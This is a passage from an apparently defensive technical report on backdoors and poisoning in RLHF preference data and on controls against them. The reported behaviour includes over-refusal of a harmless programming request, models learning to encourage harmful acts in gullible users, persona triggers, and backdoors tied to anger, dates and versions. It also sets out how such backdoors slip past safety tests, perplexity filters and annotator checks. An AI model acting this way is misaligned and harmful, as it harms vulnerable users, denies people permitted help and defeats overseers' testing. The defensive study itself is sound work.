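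These percentages overstate the effect of anger. The rare-token models were never trained on angry prompts with harmful answers marked as preferred, yet with 10% poisoning they gave harmful answers to between a third and a half of these requests. Either their backdoor also affected prompts without the rare token, or their safety training was already weak. The main comparisons include no unpoisoned model, so we can't tell which. The gap between the two kinds of poisoned model, 34 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B at 10% poisoning, better measures the effect of the angry examples.

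The backdoor may also have been poorly hidden. To measure harm on normal prompts, Dutta and colleagues used a mixed set of 200, of which only 50 were violent requests without a trigger. At 10% poisoning, Llama-3.1-8B answered 28% of the set harmfully, or about 56 prompts, so at least a few of the harmful answers were to harmless prompts. The model may therefore have answered most violent requests harmfully even without anger, which an ordinary safety test would reveal. The evidence that the backdoor was hidden is stronger for OPT-1.3B, which answered 13% of the set harmfully. That is at most 27 of the 50 violent requests, or 54%, compared with 78% when the requests were angry.

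The study is therefore better evidence that a model can learn a tone as a trigger than that the resulting failure stays hidden. But a trigger that combines two features could be very rare. If one prompt in 1,000 asked for help with violence and one in 50 were angry, and the two were unrelated, only one in 50,000 would be both. Angry people are probably more likely to ask for help with violence, so the real share would be higher, but a general test could still easily miss the failure.

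An angry reply to a refusal can act as a trigger and, unlike an invented string, can come from someone who knows nothing about the attack. Dutta and colleagues simulated a user who makes a violent request, is refused and gets angry. The model gave a harmful answer within three angry replies 75% of the time.

Searching for strange text does little against this attack. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. Adding the rare token raised the prompts' perplexity by 59%, but adding the angry sentences raised it by only 2.7%. Each angry sentence also appeared only two to four times in the poisoned data. A filter that removes out-of-place words lowered the attack's success rate on new angry sentences only from 76% to 71%.

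When GPT-5.2 checked the data for poison, it found more and raised fewer false alarms if the researchers had told it that the trigger was emotional. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could run such a check once for each kind of trigger on the list.

### Dates and versions

A date can also be a trigger. If a product adds the current date to every conversation, a backdoor that responds only to dates after testing does nothing during the tests and then affects every user at once. It would cause the most visible damage of any trigger here, but it is also among the easiest to look for, since testers only have to change the date and repeat their tests.

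Fu and colleagues tested whether models would extend such a trigger to dates they hadn't seen. In 3% of the comparisons, the prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025 and the labels were corrupted. In the rest, the prompt gave 2022 or 2023 and the labels were honest. They then tested the trained models with years from 2020 to 2027 and scored the answers with an open reward model, where a higher score is better.

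| Model and quality measured | 2020 | 2023 | 2024, poisoned | 2025, poisoned | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, helpfulness | 63.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, helpfulness | 62.7 | 63.1 | 18.8 | 17.9 | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, truthfulness | 71.0 | 71.1 | 62.5 | 57.7 | 53.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, truthfulness | 71.4 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

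The models behaved normally for the unseen earlier years and failed for the unseen later ones. The same happened with version numbers. After training on honest comparisons for versions 0.8 and 0.9 and poisoned ones for 1.1 and 1.2, the models also failed on 1.3 and 1.4 but not on 0.6 and 0.7.

Fu and colleagues call these results a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it has worked out that it is in training, then pursues other aims after release. They chose the years and versions so that the boundary between them would represent the move from training to deployment.

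A plainer explanation is that the training data paired earlier dates with good behaviour and later dates with bad behaviour, and the models learned date as an ordered feature with a cut-off between 2023 and 2024. This doesn't require the models to link later dates with deployment or to have a hidden aim, because the attacker supplied both the bad behaviour and the rule for when to show it.

The version results may not require the model to understand the order of version numbers. Every version number in the honest examples began with 0 and every one in the poisoned examples began with 1, so a model could have learned only the first digit. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness also rose from 50 at version 1.1 to 56 at version 1.4, which fits a learned response that weakens as the number moves away from the poisoned examples. If the model were inferring that it had been deployed, a higher version number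 should not make it more helpful.

The tests show that a few poisoned values can create a failure across a whole range, which matters to defenders but doesn't require deception. Better evidence of deception would be a model that recognised deployment from cues that the poisoned data had never linked to bad answers. The attack also takes more than corrupting 3% of the comparisons. The attacker can't add years to the other 97%, so the developer's data would have to contain them already.

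### Kinds of user

A trigger can also be who is asking, if the model can tell from the conversation or from what the product has stored about the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that a model can learn this kind of trigger without an attacker (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already undergone safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist and said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users rated good advice highly. A minority, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, gave high ratings when the model encouraged the harmful behavior.

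Even when only 2% of users belonged to that minority, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not call the users gullible. The model could get the best ratings only by treating the two groups differently.

The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so those tests did not reveal the harmful behaviour. In runs where every user was susceptible, adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, improved the benchmark scores but did not remove the behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that forms without malicious intent, and point out that testers would need conversations like those used in training to find the behaviour.

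Language models simulated all the users, and the researchers designed the ratings to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward such answers. Paid annotators are also harder to exploit, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can get that information when annotators hold the conversations themselves, as they did for HH-RLHF.

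### Failures that nobody planted

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can also create a conditional failure. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, then tested what happens when bad examples make up only part of the data, as they would in most real training. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and then asked it general questions. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard versions of the questions, but when they changed one question from a road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

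Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a larger effect. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, which had nothing to do with programming. But when a system prompt told it to format each answer as Python text, 22% of its answers were misaligned, as were 31% of GPT-4.1's.

Further training on 10,000 good examples removed most of the misalignment in GPT-4o, but with the coding prompt 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models became misaligned after learning to cheat on their training tasks. Safety training on chat prompts removed this misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models acted as agents.

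Testers would struggle to guess some of these triggers. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to adopt Hitler's persona from examples in which the system prompt told it to play an unexpected character. The trained models rarely named themselves as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the training prompt. Some also named themselves as Hitler when a prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters, which has the opposite meaning but shares much of the wording.

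These experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning instead of comparisons, and the researchers deliberately chose the bad examples, though not every trigger that resulted. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looked for accidental triggers in commercial models. When asked whether a correct sum was right, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and then gave the same sum as the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request, apparently because it contained financial words such as "invoice".

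Failures of this kind persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts. They made 20 variations of each prompt and sampled 100 answers to each. In most tests, the models still failed tens of per cent of the time, only slightly less often than with the original wording. An automated search had selected these prompts because they caused failures, so the rates don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

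To find the causes, Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had published its training data. They traced many of its failures to accidental patterns in the data. For instance, if the prompts in a set of programming examples are unusually formal, a model may learn to answer formal prompts with code.

### Why the symptom does not prove an attack

Training on unpoisoned data can produce the same prompt-specific failure as training on poisoned data, because the loss does not depend on why a label is wrong. Suppose a model gives worse answers to angry users. An attacker may have poisoned the comparisons that contain angry prompts, the annotators may have sincerely preferred curt replies to rude people, or the data may have contained so few angry prompts that a handful of labeling mistakes determined how the model responds to them.

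An invented string is more suspicious than a tone or a topic, since honest annotators have little reason to type it. But odd text can also get into prompts from a template or a labelling tool, and in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments a formatting instruction was enough to set off the failure. An innocent-looking trigger doesn't rule out deliberate poisoning either, because a careful attacker would choose one that looks like an accident.

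A developer can learn more about the cause of the failure from the comparisons behind it than from the failure itself. The developer can ask new annotators to judge those comparisons again without seeing the original labels, then check whether the labels the new annotators reject came from many people or from a few accounts. If many people made the same mistake, the most likely cause is unclear instructions, although someone may have tampered with those instructions. If the bad labels came from one account, they may still be honest mistakes by the only specialist on the subject, so the developer needs to know who that person is and how they have labelled everything else.

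## Vetting annotators and organising their work

Developers can protect feedback when they collect it by trying to identify bad annotators through identity checks, skill tests and questions with known answers. They can also organise the work so that no single person decides what the reward model learns about any kind of prompt. The checks on annotators work well against carelessness and fraud, but developers depend almost entirely on how they organise the work to protect against someone who labels honestly except when a trigger is present.

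| Control | Entry point it helps to close | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Banned or duplicate accounts among annotators | A real, qualified person with bad intentions |
| Skill tests | Unqualified annotators | A competent attacker |
| Gold questions | Annotators and AI raters who label carelessly or at random | Bad labels on prompts unlike the gold questions |
| Overlapping labels | Any single labeller, human or AI | Labellers who cooperate or consult the same chatbot |
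| Random assignment | Labellers who would pick their subject or their partners | Subjects with only a few specialists |
| Separate people for prompts and labels | Annotators who invent a trigger and then reward it | Labellers who target a subject that already occurs |
| Caps on each person's share | One very productive annotator | Many people working together |
| A record of who produced each comparison | Vendors or intruders who alter finished work | Bad labels that nobody has noticed yet |

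None of these controls applies to the publisher of a ready-made dataset or the operator of a hosted training platform, so a developer who relies on either has to check the data or the model afterwards.

### Identity checks and skill tests

An identity check ties each account to one real person. Its main use is to keep removed annotators from returning, as some spammers that Scale AI caught did by hiding their location. The other controls also depend on it, because someone with five accounts could otherwise exceed a cap on each person's share of the feedback.

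Skill tests remove people who can't do the job. When Ouyang and colleagues hired annotators for InstructGPT, they tested how well candidates identified harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. A capable attacker would probably do well on such a test, because someone who wants to reward harmful answers has to recognise them.

Anthropic used a lighter method for the data that became HH-RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes inviting experienced US workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Anthropic then reviewed the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data and chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. The researchers expected people who wrote well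 to judge well too, and writing was easier to check than labels. They banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter anyone by label quality. In a later comparison of about 320 samples, the annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

Both accounts are from 2022, and large developers have probably tightened their checks since. But *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) still described a system that relied on an honour code or laborious expert checks. One of the researchers works at Meta, a large buyer of such data.

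### Gold questions

A gold question is a comparison with a known answer, mixed into an annotator's normal work. Suppose an annotator flips 5% of labels at random and otherwise makes no mistakes. The chance of at least one error on 50 gold questions is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

An honest annotator who gets 5% of gold questions wrong has exactly the same chance of at least one error, so the developer has to allow some errors. In the table below, honest annotators get 10% of gold questions wrong, and the developer dismisses anyone who gets ten or more of the 50 wrong.

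| Annotator | Error rate on gold questions | Chance of dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10% | 2.5% |
| Also flips 5% of labels at random | 14% | 15% |
| Guesses every time | 50% | Almost 100% |
| Flips labels only when the trigger is present | 10% | 2.5% |

This test removes people who guess but misses most of those who flip a few labels. The developer would need about 390 gold questions per annotator to catch four in five of those who flip 5% of their labels, while wrongly dismissing one honest annotator in 20. At 100 comparisons a day, each annotator would spend nearly four days on these questions and produce no new data.

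More gold questions don't help with the last row unless some contain the trigger. If the trigger is a topic, such as heart drugs, the developer can write gold questions about it for everyone who labels that topic. A general set works less well. If one gold question in 50 concerns the topic, an annotator who answers 50 has a 64% chance of seeing at least one, and a single wrong answer is weak evidence of poisoning. If the attacker invented the trigger, nobody else can write a gold question that contains it.

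Gold questions catch honest misunderstandings. For the harmlessness part of its data, Anthropic asked annotators to choose the more harmful answer, so anyone who misread the instructions would have reversed all their labels.

Liu and colleagues identified two requirements for gold questions in preference data, where many comparisons have no clear answer. Each question needs a near-certain answer, because otherwise a wrong response may be a sincere opinion. It also has to look like the rest of the work, or annotators will take care only when they spot a gold question. The researchers recommend using a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred. To find candidates, they used a reward model to select the comparisons with the highest confidence scores. For the top tenth by confidence, the model agreed with the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six public datasets.

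They then tested 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. Some gold questions were ordinary-looking comparisons chosen in this way. Others contained an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option, which is a common check in surveys. Annotators who got every gold question right were more accurate on the remaining comparisons than those who missed at least one, and the gap was wider when the gold questions looked ordinary.

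Choosing gold questions with a reward model is risky if that model was trained on poisoned data. It may be confidently wrong about prompts that contain the trigger, and the developer would then mark down honest annotators for correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts make the final selection, which would guard against this.

Annotators who write their own prompts are harder to test, because a gold question comes with a ready-made prompt and so looks different from the rest of their work. Gold questions also become less effective with reuse. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that a group of cooperating workers can defeat them because the set is small, so a developer should replace the questions regularly.

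### Overlapping labels

A second opinion protects against a dishonest labeller even if nobody suspects that person. Suppose each comparison has a correct answer, honest annotators get it wrong 25% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of three honest annotators is then wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.25^2 \times 0.75 + 0.25^3 \approx 0.16$$

If one of the three annotators always gives the wrong label, the majority is wrong unless both of the others are right, so the probability of a wrong majority is $1 - 0.75^2$, or about 0.44.

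| Annotators per comparison | None corrupt | One corrupt | Two corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 100% | – |
| 3 | 16% | 44% | 100% |
| 5 | 10% | 26% | 58% |

With a third opinion, 44% of the labels on triggered prompts are wrong, compared with 100% when a corrupt annotator works alone, which reverses the preference. Because fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the better answer still scores higher, but its lead is only 0.25, compared with 1.69 when all three annotators are honest.

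Most developers would hesitate to pay for three labels on every comparison. A cheaper option is to have someone re-label a random sample of each annotator's work, which catches general carelessness but easily misses a backdoor. Suppose an annotator has labelled 4,000 comparisons, 200 of them poisoned, and a colleague re-labels 200 chosen at random. About ten of those will be poisoned. If honest colleagues agree 72.6% of the time, as they did for InstructGPT, the developer would expect about 55 disagreements with an honest annotator and 59 with this one, and chance alone often produces a bigger difference. The poisoned comparisons would stand out only if someone sorted the disagreements by subject or another shared feature of the prompts.

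Clearer questions reduce honest disagreement between annotators, which makes dishonest ones easier to detect. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which presents a method that trains for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, reports that annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference. When they judged the two qualities separately, agreement rose to 69% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Annotators also agreed more often with the researchers.

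### Controlling who sees which comparison

Having several annotators label the same comparison works only if they don't cooperate, and random assignment makes cooperation difficult. With 100 annotators and three labels per comparison, two conspirators will both be assigned to about one comparison in 1,650. The developer has to make the assignments, because annotators who choose their own tasks can all pick the same subject, and a vendor who assigns the work may be the attacker. Random assignment helps much less on subjects where only three annotators are qualified, so an outside specialist should re-label a sample of those comparisons.

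An attacker has the most power when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, which is how Anthropic collected its 2022 data. Rando and Tramèr suggest in a footnote that one annotator could write the prompt and another rank the answers. They add that Anthropic had not explored this because it got good results with a single annotator.

Separating prompt writing from labelling can make an attacker's own prompts help protect the model. Suppose an attacker writes 200 prompts containing an invented trigger and has one accomplice among 100 labellers. Random assignment sends the accomplice about two of those prompts. Honest people label the rest, mostly in favour of the harmless answer, which trains the reward model to ignore the trigger.

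Having one person hold a conversation and another label the replies is awkward, because the label can also determine how the conversation continues. Anthropic's annotators, for example, saw two replies at each turn and chose one to continue with. A developer could let the first annotator's choice steer the conversation and train on a second person's label. This would require one extra judgement per comparison.

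Some projects also let annotators edit the answer they prefer. Liu and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3 as an example. An annotator who can edit an answer can add a false claim that the model would never have produced, so edited answers need a second reader even where ordinary labels don't.

Caps limit how much of the data one person can supply. About 20 people produced 80% of Anthropic's data, or about 4% each on average. The harmlessness data that Rando and Tramèr poisoned contains about 42,000 comparisons, so an average member of this group would have labelled roughly 1,700 of them if all annotators split their time between tasks in the same way. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor carried over to the policy when they poisoned about 2,100 comparisons, and poisoning 212 was enough to corrupt the reward model. The most productive annotators may well have had enough influence to succeed alone, though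 there is no sign that any of them tried.

If each annotator could supply at most 1% of the comparisons, an attacker would need four accomplices to reach 5%. On a very large dataset, though, a percentage cap allows too much, since 1% of a million comparisons is 10,000. A cap of 200 comparisons per person would be safer, but the developer would then have to recruit and check 5,000 annotators. Developers can get some of the same benefit by capping each person's share of the comparisons on any one subject, which random assignment already does for common subjects.

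### A record of who produced each comparison

If a failure turns up later, the developer will want a record of who wrote the prompt, which model wrote the answers, who labelled them and when, and which version of the instructions applied. Without that record, a developer who discovers a dishonest annotator can't find and remove the rest of that person's work.

Public datasets don't always identify their annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability and adjusts how strongly their comparisons influence training. One of its datasets, MultiPref, has a unique identifier for each annotator. Another, HelpSteer2, has none, so the researchers used each label's position in the list in place of an identifier and warned that this may make the estimates less accurate.

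The record also helps against vendors and intruders, but only if they can't change it. A developer can have each label sent directly from the annotator's screen to the developer's own storage, and later compare that copy with what the vendor delivers. After a break-in like the one at Mercor, the copy would show whether anyone had altered labels. The developer should also keep old versions of the instructions, in case someone tampers with them.

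### Estimating each annotator's reliability

When several annotators label the same examples and the developer records who gave each label, the developer can do better than counting votes. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rate when nobody knows the true answers. They were working on patient records, in which several observers may describe the same patient differently.

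For comparisons, let $c$ be the answer that is truly better and $k_m$ the answer that annotator $m$ chose. The model gives each annotator a table of probabilities $h_m(k \mid c)$, the chance of choosing $k$ when $c$ is better. If $\pi_c$ is how often answer $c$ is better overall, then

$$P(c \mid \text{all labels}) \propto \pi_c \prod_m h_m(k_m \mid c)$$

The true answers and the error rates are both unknown, so the method uses its current estimate of the error rates to estimate the true answers, then uses those answers to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats. The labelling company Toloka describes these two steps in its software documentation, *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*.

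If both answers are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, the vote of an annotator with accuracy $a$ gets a weight of $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. Suppose a 90% accurate annotator prefers the first answer and two 60% accurate annotators prefer the second. The first answer gets a weight of 2.2 and the second gets 0.4 from each of its two votes, so the first wins despite having fewer votes, and the probability that it is better is 80%. A crude saboteur who always picks the worse answer gets a negative weight, so their votes still help the developer identify the better one.

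The same rule helps a careful saboteur, because the model uses a single accuracy estimate for each annotator across all comparisons. If someone labels ordinary prompts with 95% accuracy and cheats on a handful of triggered ones, their estimated accuracy stays close to 95% and their vote has a weight of 2.9. Two honest colleagues with 75% accuracy each have a combined weight of 2.2, so the saboteur outvotes them on every triggered comparison, even when both choose the right answer. A simple majority vote among the three would be wrong on 44% of those comparisons. Estimating reliability separately for each subject would help against topic triggers, but it requires many more labels per person.

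Collusion breaks the model's other main assumption, that annotators make errors independently. If several people agree on wrong answers in advance, their agreement looks like accuracy and raises their weights, while the honest annotators who contradict them look unreliable. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, try to separate the two groups by how often each pair of annotators agrees. Honest annotators' agreement rates follow a simple pattern that cooperating attackers usually disturb. For labels with two options, the method needs at least five honest annotators whose error patterns differ.

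The pattern can divide annotators into groups, but the developer still needs a way to tell which group is honest. Traganitis and Giannakis either rely on one annotator whom the developer trusts or assume that most annotators are honest. Their method also uses agreement across all the shared comparisons, so attackers who cooperate only on a rare trigger would hardly change that agreement.

*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated a workforce of 40 ordinary workers, five experts and up to 40 saboteurs. The best probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the workers. Results varied more from run to run as the number of saboteurs grew. A vote weighted by reliability did worst, and with about 30% saboteurs it was less accurate than a plain majority vote.

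Numerical grades can be more fragile, which matters now that many annotators grade answers against rubrics. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) used data in which 38 workers rated the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100, with ten workers per document. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the average error of one standard method for combining the ratings reached 93.69 points, nearly half the scale. Two defences substantially reduced the error, one of which takes a median of several weighted averages.

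A small amount of trusted checking may help more than a better formula. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied a manager who wants to select good items from workers' ratings when an unknown share of workers may behave in any way. They proved that the number of items the manager needs to check personally doesn't grow with the number of workers or items. It does grow quickly with the standard the manager sets. To halve the share of bad items allowed into the selection, the manager has to check about four times as many items, and each worker has to rate about 16 times as many. Defending against a rare trigger requires a very high standard, because a dataset that is 99.5% clean can still contain a backdoor.

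### Paying for honesty

Developers can also try to give annotators a financial incentive to work honestly. Liu and colleagues analysed a contract that pays annotators a base wage, plus a bonus if their answers to the gold questions pass a test. In ordinary statistics, such a test becomes reliable very quickly as the number of questions $n$ grows, but here a more precise test also lets annotators more safely reduce their effort to just above the pass mark. The gap between this contract and the ideal one therefore shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, so going from 25 gold questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

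The contract addresses laziness. In the study's basic model, an annotator either labels properly or guesses, and cares about pay and effort. A saboteur who wants to plant a backdoor would still collect the bonus, because they intend to label ordinary prompts carefully.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider annotators who care about how the finished model behaves and may exaggerate their preferences to influence it. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. In one of the paper's examples, an answer can have two qualities. One annotator values only the first, and the other values only the second.

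| Answer | First quality | Second quality | Total value if both are honest | Total value if the first annotator pretends to hate the second quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

A method that maximises the total picks answer A when both annotators are honest. If the first annotator lies, the method picks B, and the liar gets 3/4 instead of 1/2. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single strategic annotator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad under one existing method. They also prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method (one where no annotator can gain by lying) can end up with only $1/k$ of the best policy's value, because it must either follow one annotator alone or choose between two fixed options.

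Their compromise estimates how much each annotator values each quality, takes the median across annotators, and chooses a policy that does well even if those estimates are somewhat wrong. Exaggerated answers affect a median less than a mean. If five annotators value a quality at 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and one of those at 0.6 reports −10 instead, the mean falls from 0.52 to −1.6 but the median stays at 0.5. The method doesn't require paying annotators to be honest, and the gain from lying shrinks as each annotator labels more comparisons.

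The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Every annotator's preferences have to be a weighted sum of known qualities, the comparisons have to be fixed in advance, and the policy has to be able to produce any combination of those qualities. The annotators also have to represent the people the model will serve. Even then, one part of the error bound grows with the number of annotators. If a developer doubles that number, each person has to label four times as many comparisons to keep that part from growing, which means eight times as many labels in total.

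More fundamentally, these guarantees do not apply to a backdoor because they require every annotator's comparisons to cover the whole range of behaviour the policy might learn. If only the attacker's comparisons contain the trigger, there are no honest preferences about those prompts from which to take a median.

### Ratings from users

Most of these controls are unavailable for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because users of a chat product haven't taken a skill test, they choose their own prompts, and nobody else rates the same answer. The developer can still decide how much weight to give each rating and whether to train on it at all.

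Rate limits are the simplest measure. The attack on code in *LLM Hypnosis* used 200 poisoned examples. If the developer used at most two ratings per account in each round of training, an attacker would need 100 accounts to supply that many in one round. Accepting ratings only from accounts with a long history of ordinary use would make those accounts harder to obtain.

Giving all user ratings less weight also limits the damage, but it helps less on a rare subject, where the attacker may supply every rating. A better rule would be to ignore ratings on a subject until enough unconnected accounts have rated answers about it.

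The safest approach is to use ratings only to choose which conversations to review. The developer sends conversations that drew strong ratings to annotators who can't see the ratings, then trains on the annotators' judgements. In the attack that Hillel and colleagues simulated, the users' prompts contained the false claims, so a reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing them. Insecure code is harder to spot, and the reviewers would need to be programmers. Review would also have given OpenAI a chance to see that people were rewarding flattery before the ratings helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic.

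Hillel and colleagues call for auditing user feedback, but their experiments measured the attack and not the defences. For now, any estimate of how well these measures work therefore rests on reasoning rather than experiments.

### What the controls cost

Collecting three labels for each comparison triples the cost of labelling, and the same money could buy single labels for three times as many comparisons. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose the larger dataset, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would bring as much benefit per dollar as a smaller dataset with more checking. That approach is sensible for random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not for an invented trigger. A developer with a limited budget might buy second labels mainly for unusual prompts and for subjects where a wrong answer would be dangerous.

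Identity checks and detailed records put annotators at risk, because the more a vendor stores about them, the more an intruder can steal. Developers rarely need names, so the vendor can give each annotator a permanent code and keep the list of names separately. User review also intrudes on users' privacy, since contractors read their conversations with a chatbot.

Strict monitoring can also make the labels worse. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that it is plausible and testable that working conditions influence annotators in ways that systematically distort their labels, but we don't yet know how large the effect is. Anthropic's experience suggests that better conditions can help. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where they paid per task. They also invited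 their regular annotators to a shared chat channel, and raised pay when people reported that one type of model was slow to answer. Such a channel also gives honest annotators somewhere to report suspicious instructions.

Dismissing annotators for disagreement can exclude honest minority views, and this harm is the hardest to measure. If Anthropic had dismissed everyone who disagreed with its researchers more than a third of the time, the average annotator would have lost the job. Whether disagreement should count against someone depends on what the developer wants annotators for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who provide evidence about a question from annotators who have the authority to settle it. An annotator who prefers the wrong dose of a drug has made an error, but one who finds a joke offensive when colleagues don't may be giving the developer information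 it needs.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out the annotators with the most inconsistent judgements from two datasets. This flipped the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They take this as evidence that current practice treats noise as people's values. It also means that whoever sets the filter can change verdicts without editing any labels, so a developer should control and record changes to the filter as carefully as changes to the data.

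The study also offers a way to test whether annotators agree with themselves, which is fairer than testing whether they agree with colleagues. The developer repeats a comparison weeks later, rewords it or swaps the order of the answers. Someone with an unusual but sincere view should give much the same label each time, unlike someone who is guessing. But an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will also be consistent, despite answering a different question from the one the developer meant to ask, and a saboteur who follows a fixed rule may be more consistent than honest annotators. Before removing a consistent annotator who disagrees with the rest, a developer should ask for their reasons and have other people with a similar background label the same comparisons.

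## Screening the comparisons before training

Even a well-run annotation project can let poisoned comparisons through, and developers who download a ready-made dataset had no control over how it was collected. Before training, developers can run filters that score how suspicious each comparison is and flag the highest-scoring ones for review.

Most filters flag labels that seem wrong, but honest disagreement among annotators also produces many of those. Searching for harmful prompts doesn't help either, since safety data is supposed to contain them.

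### How much a good filter gets wrong

In the worked example, 200 of 40,000 comparisons are poisoned. Suppose a filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 180 poisoned comparisons and 1,990 honest ones, or 2,170 in total. Only about 8% of the flagged comparisons are poisoned, and 20 poisoned ones stay in the data.

| Poisoned comparisons caught | Honest comparisons wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged that are poisoned | Poisoned comparisons left |
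|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 2,170 | 8% | 20 |
| 90% | 1% | 578 | 31% | 20 |
| 99% | 5% | 2,188 | 9% | 2 |
| 50% | 1% | 498 | 20% | 100 |
| 100% | 25% | 10,150 | 2% | 0 |

The last row describes a filter that always identifies the harmful answer and flags every comparison in which the annotator preferred it. Honest annotators in the example prefer the harmful answer a quarter of the time, so even this filter flags about 50 honest comparisons for every poisoned one.

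The total number of flags is not enough to tell whether an attack has occurred. The filter in the first row would flag 2,000 comparisons in an unpoisoned dataset and 2,170 in this one.

The remaining 20 poisoned comparisons may still matter, because honest comparisons don't contain an invented trigger and so don't counteract them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) similarly concludes that filters for pretraining text would have to catch almost every poisoned document. In its experiments, backdoors planted during pretraining also survived clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, so even perfect screening of comparisons doesn't guarantee a clean model.

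### Comparing each label with another judgement

To find wrong labels, a developer can ask a small group of trusted people to label some comparisons, train a separate reward model on those alone, and use it to score both answers in every other comparison. The developer then flags any comparison in which the rejected answer scores well above the preferred one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 2.9 means a 95% chance that a trusted person would have chosen the rejected answer. Requiring a larger lead wrongly flags fewer honest comparisons but misses more poisoned ones.

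This filter needs trusted data on the subject the attacker chose. If the trusted comparisons don't cover heart drugs, for example, the reward model can't reliably judge labels about them. The filter also fails when the attacker's labels are correct by the usual standard, which sometimes happens.

The results in *Best-of-Venom* can be used to estimate how well a clean reward model would screen out poisoned comparisons. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained reward models on their two datasets without the poison and tested them on held-out comparisons, some honest and some like the attacker's. In the most common kind of poisoned comparison, an answer that praised or criticised the target was preferred to an ordinary rejected answer. On HH-RLHF, a filter that flagged every comparison whose label the clean reward model disagreed with would catch 42% of these and wrongly flag 28% of the honest comparisons.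 On the Reddit data, it would catch only 20% and wrongly flag 27%, which is worse than flagging comparisons at random. This is because the attacker's answers were often better than the rejected answers apart from the planted mention.

The developer can also have an independent language model label every comparison again. The developer gives it the prompt and both answers but not the original label, and has it judge them in both orders in case it favours the first answer. A large language model's training data includes something about most subjects, unlike the small trusted set used to train a reward model. But the language model may make the same mistakes as the annotators, especially if they consulted a similar chatbot, and it may also have a backdoor.

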